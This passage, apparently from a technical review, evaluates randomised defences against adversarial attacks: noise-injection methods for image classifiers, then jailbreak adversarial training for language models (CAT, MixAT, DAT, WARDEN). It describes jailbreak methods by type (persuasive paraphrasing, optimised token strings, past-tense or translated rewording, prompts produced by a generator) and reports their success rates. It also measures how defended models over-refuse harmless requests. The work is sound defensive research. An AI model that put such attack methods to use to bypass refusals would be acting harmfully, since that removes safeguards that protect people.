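$$\tilde v_i = v_i+\alpha_l\,\eta_i,\qquad \eta_i\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma_l^2),$$

where $\sigma_l$ is the standard deviation of the weights in that layer. If it is 0.05 and the scale $\alpha_l$ is 0.2, each weight moves at random by about 0.01. The scale is the only new parameter per layer, and gradient descent adjusts it along with the weights. The same formula can add noise to the image or to the values between layers.

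The training loss is the average of the losses on clean and attacked images. The clean loss pushes the noise scales towards zero, because noise causes mistakes on clean images and brings no benefit. When He and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 on clean images only, every scale fell below 0.01, and the network had 0% accuracy under PGD attack.

The adversarial half of the loss can push the noise scales up. Suppose a linear classifier has equal numbers of $+a$ and $-a$ weights, and the attacker computes the gradient with one draw of the noise while the classifier predicts with another. At a scale of 1, the noise flips the sign of 16% of the weights, so the attack moves the score only 68% as far as it would without noise. More noise therefore lowers the adversarial loss. An attacker who averages 100 draws gets almost every sign right, which removes this benefit. He et al. instead explain the balance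 by treating the noise as regularisation, which has no effect if the scale is too small and reduces accuracy on both clean and adversarial images if it is too large.

In the trained ResNet-20, the first five layers had noise scales between 0.05 and 0.77, and the rest had almost no noise. In another run, He and colleagues turned the noise off while computing the attack but kept it on for the weight update. One scale rose to 5.86, and accuracy under PGD was only 18.11%. They suspect exploding gradients, but a large scale would also be expected if the attack never adapts to the noise, because more noise then always helps.

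The table shows their results for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Training | Noise at test time | Clean | FGSM | 7-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | none | 83.84% | 46.55% | 39.14% |
| PNI on weights | on | 84.89% | 54.48% | 45.94% |
| PNI on weights | off | 85.48% | 42.55% | 31.45% |
| PNI on the image | on | 85.10% | 50.78% | 43.25% |
| PNI on layer outputs | on | 85.22% | 51.41% | 43.83% |

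Adding noise to the weights raised clean accuracy by 1.1 points and accuracy under PGD by 6.8 points. Across seven ResNets of different depths and widths, the gain under PGD ranged from 1.4 to 7.7 points.

With the noise off, the same ResNet-20 was 7.7 points less robust than the PGD-trained one, and six of the seven networks fell below their baselines. Training with noise therefore did not usually produce more robust weights. This may be partly because half of the training was on clean images, which tends to raise clean accuracy but lower robustness. The measured gain depends on noise at test time, and that noise could make the network more robust or just harder to attack.

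He and colleagues argue for the first explanation. PNI passes the five-item checklist for obfuscated gradients, and its accuracy stops falling after about 40 PGD steps and stays above the baseline at 100. But Popovic and colleagues found that the checklist is unreliable for defences that inject noise, and He and colleagues did not report an attack that averages several noise draws at each step. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest successful change, gave mixed results. It needed an average l2 change of 2.62 against a PNI-trained ResNet-18 and 2.39 against the baseline, but 1.95 and 1.97 respectively for a wide ResNet-20.

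### Adv-BNN and its re-test

*Adv-BNN* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018) gives every weight its own noise level. The network is Bayesian, so it learns a distribution over each weight instead of a single value. Weight $i$ is normally distributed with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$, both learned during training.

For each batch, the trainer runs PGD with new weights at every step, draws another set of weights, and updates the means and standard deviations to reduce the loss on the attacked images. It also adds a penalty for straying from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $s_0$. For one weight, before scaling, the penalty is

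$$\log\frac{s_0}{\sigma_i}+\frac{\sigma_i^2+\mu_i^2}{2s_0^2}-\frac12.$$

The penalty keeps the noise from vanishing by growing as $\sigma_i$ shrinks below $s_0$. With $s_0=0.1$ and a mean of 0, the penalty is 0 at $\sigma_i=0.1$, 1.8 at 0.01 and 4.1 at 0.001. At test time, the network averages its predictions over 10 to 20 draws of the noise.

On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 0.035, Adv-BNN had 45.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 31.1% for adversarial training. On unperturbed images, Adv-BNN had 79.7% accuracy and adversarial training had 80.3%. The Bayesian network without adversarial training was not robust. Liu and colleagues drew one set of weights per attack step and argued that the noise cancels out over many steps. Raising the number of steps from 20 to 1,000 hardly changed the accuracy.

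In *Comment on Adv-BNN*, Zimmermann (2019) attacked the network Liu and colleagues had trained, using gradients averaged over many random draws at every step. The dataset was STL-10, which contains 96 by 96 pixel photographs. The first row below is Liu and colleagues' baseline, and Zimmermann produced the other rows. Averaging makes no difference in the first two rows because those networks are not random.

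| Training | Clean | Budget 0.035, single draws | Averaged | Budget 0.07, single draws | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, original | 63.2% | 27.4% | same | 7.0% | same |
| Adversarial training, retuned | 53.9% | 30.6% | same | 10.8% | same |
| Adv-BNN | 59.9% | 37.6% | 30.3% | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Adv-BNN trained on the averaged attack | 53.2% | 38.2% | 31.2% | 31.2% | 13.4% |

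Averaging reduced Adv-BNN's lead over the original baseline from 10.2 points to 2.9 at the smaller budget and from 14.1 to 1.6 at the larger one. With averaging, Adv-BNN was 0.3 points behind the retuned baseline at the smaller budget and 2.2 behind at the larger. But the retuned baseline is not clearly better, because its clean accuracy is six points lower than Adv-BNN's. The three networks seem to make different compromises between clean and robust accuracy.

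When trained on the averaged attack, Adv-BNN scored 0.6 and 2.6 points higher than the retuned baseline, with similar clean accuracy. The 2.6-point lead is too large to be sampling error on 8,000 test images, but it comes from comparing one network of each kind, and Zimmermann notes that the choice of settings could explain it. He did not test the CIFAR-10 networks because of problems in the published code.

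### Why more steps do not replace averaging

Zimmermann also found that running the single-draw attack for more than 150 steps did not make it stronger. In the first section's example, a single noisy gradient has the right sign 58% of the time. At that rate, with a budget of 8 brightness levels and steps of 2, a colour value that the attacker should raise keeps moving up and down between its limits. In the long run, it averages only 3.8 levels above its starting point, and further steps do not raise that average.

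Averaging 100 draws brings the average change to almost the full 8 levels. With single draws, taking steps a quarter as long brings it to 6.7 levels, which is why Gao and colleagues could sometimes replace averaging with many small steps. So if accuracy levels off as the number of steps rises, as it did for PNI and Adv-BNN, that is weak evidence that an attack has found the worst change.

### Learn2Perturb

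Jeddi, Shafiee and colleagues (2020), in *Learn2Perturb*, add noise to the output of each convolution, with a separate learned scale $\theta$ for every value in the output. They argue that PNI is limited because its noise tends to shrink during training. Learn2Perturb alternates between two updates:

1. Hold the noise scales fixed and update the weights, with the noise on.
2. Hold the weights fixed and update the scales, using the classification loss plus a term proportional to $-\sqrt\theta/\tau$.

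The extra term pushes the noise scale $\theta$ upward with a force proportional to $1/\sqrt\theta$, so the push is ten times as strong at a scale of 0.01 as at 1. The divisor $\tau$ grows slowly with the number of epochs, which weakens the push and lets training converge. A minimum value also keeps the scales above zero.

On ResNet-20, Learn2Perturb had 83.62% clean accuracy and 51.13% accuracy under 7-step PGD, the latter 5.2 points higher than PNI. A version that set the noise scales without using the classification loss still reached 50.23% under PGD, but its clean accuracy was 2.5 points lower. Most of the robustness gain therefore came from adding more noise, while learning where to add it mainly helped preserve clean accuracy.

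Jeddi and colleagues also ran an EOT attack with 80 draws per step, but in the main text they do not name the network they attacked. The other figures below are for an 18-layer ResNet, their largest.

| Training | Clean | 7-step PGD | PGD with 80 draws per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 85.46% | 43.9% | not random |
| PNI | 87.21% | 49.42% | 48.65% |
| Adv-BNN | 82.15% | 53.62% | 51.19% |
| Learn2Perturb | 85.30% | 56.06% | 53.34% |

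If the network is the same, averaging lowered the accuracy of the three methods by only 0.8 to 2.7 points, much less than the drop Zimmermann found on STL-10. The different dataset may explain this, or the attack may still have been too weak, as the early attacks on random transformations were.

Learn2Perturb's lead also depends on the baseline. It would be under three points instead of nine against Wong and colleagues' PGD training, which reached 50.69% on a network of about the same size under a 50-step attack with ten restarts. Other parts of the comparison need caution too, because the same result, 54.62% with a spread of 0.06, appears in six cells of one table, for two methods and three networks, and another table gives 54.84% for one of them.

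Jeddi and colleagues' results for the Carlini–Wagner attack show how easily randomness can defeat an attack that stops at the decision boundary. Under the standard attack, Learn2Perturb's accuracy was 83.6%, about the same as on clean images. When the attack's confidence setting was raised to 5, which makes it continue past the boundary, accuracy fell to 34.8% for Learn2Perturb, 16.0% for Adv-BNN and 0.8% for PNI. The higher setting permits larger changes, so these figures are not robust accuracies at a fixed budget. But they suggest that the standard attack often failed because new random noise had moved the boundary slightly.

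### Random weight sampling

The largest reported gain is in *Adversarial Robustness through Random Weight Sampling* (Ma, Dong and Xu, NeurIPS 2023). The method multiplies the values entering one layer by random weights $\mu+\sigma\delta$, where $\delta$ is standard normal noise and training adjusts $\mu$ and $\sigma$. A lower bound on the sum of the $\sigma$ values makes the gradients from two draws of the noise unlikely to be similar, and an upper bound protects accuracy on clean inputs.

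The lower bound accounts for nearly all of the gain. These are the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Version | Clean | FGSM | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 81.84% | 56.70% | 52.16% | 47.69% |
| Random weights, no bounds | 83.64% | 58.93% | 54.59% | 54.99% |
| Random weights, fixed $\sigma$ | 82.62% | 65.18% | 67.75% | 72.03% |
| Random weights, learned $\sigma$ with bounds | 83.69% | 66.49% | 69.48% | 73.56% |

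An AutoAttack score of 73.56% would put a small network trained without extra data level with the leader of RobustBench. The random network's accuracy also rises from FGSM to PGD to AutoAttack, when it should fall as the attacks get stronger, as it does for the ordinary network. A one-step attack that beats an iterative one is the first warning sign on Athalye and colleagues' list.

The published test procedure explains the pattern. The attacker draws $\delta$ once and uses it for every PGD step, and the network then draws a new $\delta$ to classify the result. More PGD steps therefore only fit the perturbation more closely to a draw that the network will not use again. Ma and colleagues describe the switch to a new draw as turning a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the network, into a black-box one. But an attacker who knows the network can average over its noise.

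### How many samples the attacker and the defender use

Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, analyse this mismatch geometrically. The attacker computes a change $\delta$ from one set of draws, and the network classifies the result with another. Let $m$ be the lead of the correct class over a rival class in the second set, $g$ the gradient of that lead, and $\varphi$ the angle between $-g$ and $\delta$. If the outputs are linear in the image, the change fails to make the rival win as long as

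$$\|\delta\|_2<\frac{m}{\|g\|_2\cos\varphi}.$$

If the angle is 90 degrees or more, no change of any size in that direction works. Without randomness, an attacker can make the angle zero, and the distance to the decision boundary is then the usual one.

Suppose the average gradient has length 1, the lead is also 1, and the noise in a single gradient has a total variance of 9, spread over many inputs. The table shows the typical angle and the size of the smallest successful change.

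| Attacker's draws | Angle, 1 prediction draw | Angle, 100 prediction draws | Size needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84° | 72° | 3.2 |
| 10 | 77° | 46° | 1.4 |
| 100 | 72° | 23° | 1.04 |

Using more noise draws helps the attacker, but the number of draws the defender uses doesn't change the size of the perturbation needed to fool the network. More draws at prediction reduce the angle between the attack and the measured gradient, but they also shorten that gradient by averaging out its noise, and the two effects cancel.

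Experiments on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (a set of clothing images) are consistent with this. Accuracy under attack fell as the attacker used more draws. Däubener and Fischer then fixed the attacker's draws at 100 and varied the defender's from 1 to 100. For a CIFAR-10 network that randomly switches off some of its values, accuracy under attack went from 47.18% to 47.02%. The largest change among their six networks was from 44.67% to 47.96%.

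They conclude that attackers can never fully offset the randomness, because the prediction stays random. This is true of the angle, but it does not show that the randomness protects the network. A network that averages 100 draws is nearly deterministic, and in these experiments it was about as robust as one that used a single draw. Any robustness that remains under a well-sampled attack seems to come from averaging over nearby networks, much as Lucas and colleagues found for randomised smoothing.

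By this standard, only some of the reported gains have been reasonably tested. Adv-BNN's gain on STL-10 disappeared under such a test. Learn2Perturb has the best evidence of the four, from a test with 80 draws per step, but a result at only one number of draws can't show whether accuracy would keep falling with more. The same test covers PNI, but its 6.8-point gain on ResNet-20 was measured with single draws. The 17-point gain from random weight sampling was measured against an attack that used one draw in total, so it is not evidence of robustness.

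### Whether a random classifier can beat every fixed one

*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui et al., 2020) proved that for any fixed classifier, some random mixture of two classifiers has a lower worst-case risk. The mixture combines a classifier $h_1$ with $h_2$, the best classifier for data altered by the best attack on $h_1$. It uses $h_1$ with probability $\alpha$ and $h_2$ otherwise.

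The theorem covers two classes and an attacker who does not randomise and who pays a cost. In the main version, every image the attacker changes costs $\lambda$, and every error earns 1. Take $\lambda=0.3$ and $\alpha=0.8$:

- **Images near the boundary of $h_1$.** Against $h_1$ alone, an attack earns $1-0.3=0.7$. Here $h_2$ gives the opposite answer to $h_1$, so against the mixture the attack succeeds 80% of the time and earns 0.5. Leaving the image alone earns 0.2.
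- **Images slightly further away.** The attacker cannot fool $h_1$, but can now move the image to a place where $h_2$ is wrong. This succeeds 20% of the time and costs 0.3, so it is not worth doing.

The mixture therefore lowers the attacker's total. But the theorem requires $\alpha$ to be larger than both $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, and less than 1, and this range shrinks to nothing as the penalty for changing the input approaches zero. In standard robustness tests, changes within the budget carry no penalty, so the theorem does not guarantee any gain there.

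Pinot and colleagues also built such a mixture. It used an adversarially trained network 80% of the time and a second network, trained on adversarial examples against the first, the rest of the time. On CIFAR-10, the mixture had 55% accuracy under 100-step PGD, compared with 42% for adversarial training, but its clean accuracy was three points lower. The attacker could compute the average over the two networks exactly, without having to estimate it by sampling.

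Even with exact averaging, PGD stalls if the two networks' weighted gradients point in opposite directions and cancel, though a step either way might fool one of the networks. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) calls an attack inconsistent if, on an image that every member classifies correctly, it can miss an adversarial example that exists. Testing with such an attack overstates the ensemble's robustness. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) notes that existing methods for building random ensembles have turned out to be more vulnerable than their designers claimed. It also proves that a random ensemble is never less robust than its worst member. A fixed classifier that averages the members' outputs can be less robust than any of them, as the paper shows with an example of two linear classifiers.

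In *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) distinguish between beating every classifier in a given family, which a random mixture can do, and beating every possible classifier. Suppose one change to an image fools only the first of two classifiers and another change fools only the second. An attacker who picks the right change always defeats either classifier alone, but defeats a random choice between them only half the time. However, a fixed classifier outside the family might resist both changes.

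With two classes and free changes, a fixed classifier at least as good as the random one always exists. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the random classifier answers "cat", and let the fixed classifier $h_t$ answer "cat" whenever $p(x)$ exceeds a threshold $t$. If an attacker can push $p$ down to 0.7 on a picture of a cat, the random classifier errs 30% of the time. The fixed classifier errs for thresholds between 0.7 and 1, which is 30% of all thresholds. The same holds for the other class, so the worst-case risk $R$ of the random classifier $h$ is an average:

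$$R(h)=\int_0^1 R(h_t)\,dt.$$

At least one threshold must do as well as the average. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues describe the fixed classifiers needed for random ensembles and for noise in the input or the parameters. Computing $p(x)$ for a noisy network takes many draws, so a fixed replacement may need more computation to run. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) also gives a general way to remove randomness from classifiers that add noise to their input, while keeping their performance.

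The threshold argument fails with three classes. Take one image each of a cat, a dog and a truck, and suppose the attacker can turn any two of them into the same ambiguous picture. A fixed classifier must pick one class for each of the three ambiguous pictures, so at most one original image can have both of its ambiguous versions classified correctly, and worst-case accuracy is at most one in three. A classifier that picks at random between the two possible classes is right half the time on every image. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, use graph theory to study such conflicts on discrete data, and find that randomisation can matter a great deal with many classes. The random classifier has this advantage only if the attacker gets one try, since repeated attempts would soon succeed.

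### Training noise from an undervolted GPU

A random network is harder to evaluate than a fixed one, so noise that exists only during training is attractive. In *Faults That Fortify*, Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2026) get this noise from the hardware by lowering a graphics card's voltage until it is barely stable, which makes some of its arithmetic slightly wrong. The trained network then runs at normal voltage and always gives the same answer for the same image.

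The researchers measured the faults by repeating a multiplication a billion times and comparing the results bit by bit. Nearly all the errors were in the bits that store a number's precise value, and few were in those that set its order of magnitude. Running an already trained network at the lower voltage barely changed its accuracy.

They trained three small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with and without adversarial training, at normal and reduced voltage. Under 100-step PGD, the undervolted networks were more accurate in every comparison, including those with adversarial training, though the gain was smaller for MobileNetV3, the deepest of the three. Lowering the voltage from 1.031 to 0.806 volts also cut power use by 38.8%, almost exactly as expected if power is proportional to the square of the voltage.

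The networks are deterministic at test time, so random gradients cannot explain the gain, but chance in training still could. Omidi and colleagues matched the random seeds, but a single arithmetic error can make two otherwise identical training runs diverge, as a new seed would. Their curves have no error bars, and they did not use AutoAttack. Several runs at each voltage would show whether the gain exceeds ordinary variation between runs, and adding noise of the same size in software would show whether the faults cause it.

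## Randomly mixed attacks in the training of language models

Someone who attacks a chatbot usually wants it to answer a request that it should refuse. Adversarial training against this threat uses harmful requests altered to get past the model's refusals. MixAT, a method from 2025, rewords the requests in a randomly chosen half of its training batches, and in every batch it also perturbs the numbers that represent the request inside the model. After MixAT training, 15% of harmful requests got through to a 7-billion-parameter model in at least one of seven forms, compared with 67.5% after training on the numerical perturbations alone. The gain seems to come from combining the two kinds of attack rather than from the random choice, because a version of MixAT that rewords the requests in every batch was about as robust.

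Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), from February 2026, samples its training prompts from a generative model. It resists prompts from that generator much better than MixAT does, but it is no better against other attacks.

### Why text needs different attacks

An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but can't change a word by a similarly small amount. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one, called an embedding. An attacker can use gradients to find changes to these numbers that make a harmful answer more likely, but the changed numbers usually don't correspond to any token.

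A trainer can attack either the wording of a prompt or its embeddings. Changing the wording produces prompts that a user could type, but finding good ones can be slow. R2D2, an early method that searches for harmful strings of tokens during training, took 16 hours on eight graphics cards for a 7-billion-parameter model. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux and Günnemann (2024) instead run a gradient attack on the embeddings, which they call continuous adversarial training (CAT). This takes orders of magnitude less compute than searching for new wording at every step, and they found that the robustness can carry over to attacks made of real words.

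A harmful request has no correct label, so the loss also has to change. The trainer pairs each request $x$ with a harmful answer $\hat y$ to discourage and a refusal $y_s$ to encourage, and mixes in harmless conversations $(x_u,y_u)$:

$$L=\log P_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)-\log P_\theta(y_s\mid x+\delta)-\log P_\theta(y_u\mid x_u).$$

The attacker chooses the perturbation $\delta$ to make the harmful answer likely, and the trainer then lowers $L$. Without the harmless conversations, the model could lower its loss by refusing everything.

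Evaluations need to measure both resistance to attacks and usefulness. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, usually as judged by another language model. The "at least one" success rate counts a request if any attack in the set works on it, so it is the counterpart of union accuracy. Evaluators measure usefulness by counting how many harmless requests the model still answers. XSTest, for example, includes 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Attack success rates alone can hide a loss of usefulness. A model trained with R2D2 stopped every attack that used optimised strings but answered only 30% of a set of simple harmless questions.

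### How MixAT mixes its attacks

Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, start from CAT and move the centre of the perturbation. Instead of always perturbing the original request, they often perturb a reworded one. Each batch works as follows:

1. With probability $\alpha$, normally 0.5, use reworded requests. Otherwise, keep the original wording.
2. For reworded requests, draw a paraphrase at random from 40 persuasion strategies.
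3. Take ten gradient steps on the embeddings, within an l2 budget of 0.075.
4. Update the model on the loss above, always with the same one-sentence refusal as the safe answer.

The type of batch and the paraphrase are chosen at random, but the embedding attack runs in every batch, so the method differs somewhat from the random choice that Madaan and colleagues made for image classifiers. A variant called DualAT is closer to theirs because it randomly draws either a reworded batch with no perturbation or an original batch with a perturbation.

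The table shows results for Zephyr-7B on 40 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. The seven forms are the plain request, persuasive paraphrases, prompts rewritten by three automated methods, optimised strings of tokens, and jailbreaks written by people.

| Training | At least one success | XSTest answered | Multiple choice (MMLU) | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 98.8% | 56.2% | none |
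| R2D2 | 77.5% | 33.6% | 56.1% | $192 |
| CAT, retrained | 67.5% | 50.0% | 54.5% | $20 |
| Reworded requests only | 77.5% | 94.0% | 56.4% | $9 |
| DualAT | 22.5% | 47.2% | 56.1% | not given |
| MixAT | 15.0% | 74.0% | 55.8% | $11 |
| MixAT with some optimised strings | 7.5% | 56.4% | 55.9% | $80 |

(The text of the paper gives 12.5% for MixAT, which matches a table that leaves out the human-written jailbreaks.)

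MixAT also did much better than CAT on larger models. Its rate was 15.0% on Qwen2.5-14B, compared with 92.5% for CAT, and 7.5% on Qwen2.5-32B, compared with 82.5% for CAT. On Mistral-7B, MixAT's rate was still 52.5%.

MixAT took less time to train than CAT because it ran for 300 steps instead of 760, although each step took about 48 seconds on the same hardware, compared with 32 for CAT. The shorter schedule doesn't explain MixAT's robustness, since attacks had a 75% success rate against a model trained with CAT on a similarly short schedule.

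The claim that MixAT preserves usefulness holds for multiple-choice questions but not for some other tests. On Llama3-8B, MixAT reduced the share of XSTest requests answered from 98.0% to 40.0%. It also lowered scores on MT-Bench, which tests open-ended answers, from 73.3 to 55.6 on the same model and from 85.3 to 62.3 on Qwen2.5-14B. CAT lowered MT-Bench scores less on both models.

### Attacks that were absent from training

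MixAT trains on plain requests and persuasive paraphrases, so five of the seven forms in the test were absent from its training. On Zephyr-7B, the three automated rewriting methods never succeeded, optimised strings succeeded on 12.5% of requests, and human-written jailbreaks succeeded on 5%. Dékány and colleagues tried two further attacks on Llama3-8B, which succeeded on 0% and 8%. The robustness therefore extends to attacks not used in training, although the subjects of the requests were less novel because the training set resembled HarmBench.

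Small differences in these tables mean little, because each of the 40 requests accounts for 2.5 percentage points and the attacks are partly random. Three rounds of attacks on the same CAT model gave "at least one" rates of 70%, 40% and 55%, while three rounds on MixAT gave 12.5%, 17.5% and 15%. Even so, CAT's best round was far worse than MixAT's worst. A test on 240 requests, without the optimised strings or human-written jailbreaks, gave a similar result, with 56.2% for CAT and 6.7% for MixAT.

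### What happens without the coin flip

Dékány and colleagues varied $\alpha$ in steps of 0.1. At $\alpha = 1$, every batch contains reworded requests, so the choice is no longer random. The "at least one" rate was 12.5% at this setting and 15.0% at the default of 0.5, a difference of one request. From 0.1 upward, the rate varied between 5.0% and 22.5% with no clear trend.

The version without the coin flip also answered 93.6% of XSTest requests, compared with 74.0% for the default. Part of this gap may be luck, because three default training runs with different seeds ranged from 62.8% to 88.4%. However, three of the 40 plain harmful requests succeeded against the version without the coin flip, and none against the default. Including some plain requests in training may well help the model refuse them, but alternating the two kinds of batch in a fixed order would include just as many.

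Even at $\alpha=1$, the paraphrases are still random. No experiment replaces the random draw from 40 strategies with a fixed rotation or a single strategy.

The DualAT results are better evidence that variety helps. Embedding attacks alone gave a rate of 75.0% and reworded requests alone gave 77.5%, but an even mixture gave 22.5% and a mixture with 70% reworded requests gave 15.0%. The two kinds of training complement each other, though mixtures with 20% or 30% reworded requests were barely better than either alone. Here too, no run used a fixed cycle or averaged both losses on every batch, so the results don't show that randomness caused the gain.

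When Dékány and colleagues generated all the attacks against the original model before training began, the attack success rate rose from 15% to 25% on Zephyr-7B and from 25% to 55% on Llama3-8B. Attacks prepared in advance do not adapt to the model as it changes, which is a more likely reason for the increase than the loss of fresh randomness.

*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) compared random and adversarial perturbations of the same size, applied to the values inside a network's hidden layers. The adversarial perturbations were in the direction that raised the loss. The tasks were classifying images, detecting descriptions of injuries in text, and generating text with Llama-2-7B-chat. Adversarial perturbations usually gave a better trade-off between ordinary performance and robustness to new failures, although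 random ones sometimes matched them in the text classification task. This suggests that in language models too, random noise is generally a poor substitute for adversarial perturbations of the same size. The experiment didn't include jailbreaks or test choosing between attacks at random.

### Sampling prompts from a distribution

In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier methods train on too narrow a set of prompts. A model can resist an elaborate optimised attack and still answer the same request when it is rephrased in the past tense or translated into another language. Their method, DAT, widens the set with a diffusion language model. Because this kind of model can fill in missing text anywhere in a document, it can take a harmful answer and generate prompts that might have led to it.

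For each of 100 harmful behaviours, they sampled 1,000 prompts, tried them on the model they were about to train, and kept the 16 that worked best. They then ran a CAT-style embedding attack on these 1,600 prompts:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{y}\,\mathbb E_{x\sim p(x\mid y)}\Big[\max_{\delta}L_{\text{adv}}(x+\delta,y,y_s)\Big]+\lambda L_{\text{KL}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{adv}}$ combines the harmful-answer and refusal terms from the earlier loss, and $L_{\text{KL}}$ keeps the model's answers to harmless prompts close to the original ones. The prompt distribution does not adapt during training, unlike the learned image distributions of Dong and colleagues.

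The table shows attack success on Llama3-8B for 100 behaviours from JailbreakBench, another benchmark. The random edits are 1,000 scrambled versions of each request, and the generated prompts come from the same diffusion method that produced DAT's training data.

| Training | Optimised strings | Automated rewriting | Random edits | Plain request, 1,000 tries | Generated prompts | Any attack | XSTest |
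|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| MixAT with optimised strings | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Generated prompts, no embedding attack | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

DAT halved the worst-case success rate, but on the one attack that resembles its training data. Without the generated prompts, the rate for "any attack" would be between 8% and 18% for DAT and between 4% and 10% for MixAT. On Qwen2.5-14B, DAT had 18% overall and MixAT 75%, and again they were about level on everything except the generated prompts. (The XSTest figures aren't comparable with MixAT's own, since the undefended Llama3-8B scores 66.0% here and 98.0% there.)

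MixAT's 77% is still a failure. Its good results on unseen attacks did not extend to this one, which tries 1,024 generated prompts per behaviour and counts as successful if any one of them works.

Hu and colleagues also varied the number and quality of the prompts. Increasing the number of prompts per behaviour from one to 16 cut the success rate of generated prompts from 54% to 22%, which supports the case for variety. Training on the 16 least effective prompts left a success rate of 61%, so training on one good prompt worked better than training on 16 poor ones. Neither experiment separates the effect of randomness from the effect of the prompts it produced. A comparison with training on an equally varied, handwritten list would help separate them.

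They also prove that if the generator's prompts differ from real ones by an average total variation distance of $\varepsilon$, and the loss stays between $-M$ and $M$, the expected robust losses under the two distributions differ by at most $2M\varepsilon$. They don't measure $\varepsilon$. Keeping only the best 16 of 1,000 prompts also changes the distribution, so the bound doesn't directly cover the data they trained on.

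### Harder and more varied attacks without more chance

If the attacks themselves matter, rather than the random mixing, a trainer can choose or weight them deliberately. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to the examples that the model handles worst. Its method, WARDEN, weights an example with loss $L_i$ in proportion to $e^{L_i/\tau}$ and adjusts $\tau$ during training. For three examples with losses of 2.0, 0.5 and 0.5, the hardest gets 69% of the weight when $\tau$ is 1 and 37% when $\tau$ is 10.

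On Llama3-8B, adding WARDEN to MixAT reduced successful optimised-string attacks from five in 40 to two, but these counts are too small to support a firm conclusion. Adding it to CAPO, a method related to CAT that needs no harmless conversations, produced a larger gain, cutting average attack success on Mistral-7B from 44.1% to 20.6%. On Zephyr-7B, the same combination cut attack success from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the share of simple harmless questions the model answered also fell, from 97.5% to 47.5%. Zhang and colleagues caution that emphasising hard examples doesn't guarantee robustness to very different attacks.

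Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) optimise for variety directly in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*. They look for several changes to an early layer that shift a later layer strongly and in different directions, by maximising the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the matrix of shifts. Two shifts of length 1 score 1.41 if they are identical and 2 if they are at right angles. To check that the resulting harmful answers differ, they group the answers by meaning and compute the entropy of the groups. Four answers with the same meaning score 0, and four with different meanings score 1.39.

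They report more varied answers and better resistance to jailbreaks than earlier methods. One baseline, Deep-Refusal, removes the model's internal refusal signal at randomly chosen layers and token positions, so they are comparing optimised variety with random variety. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of randomness, because the two methods also change the model's internal values in different ways.
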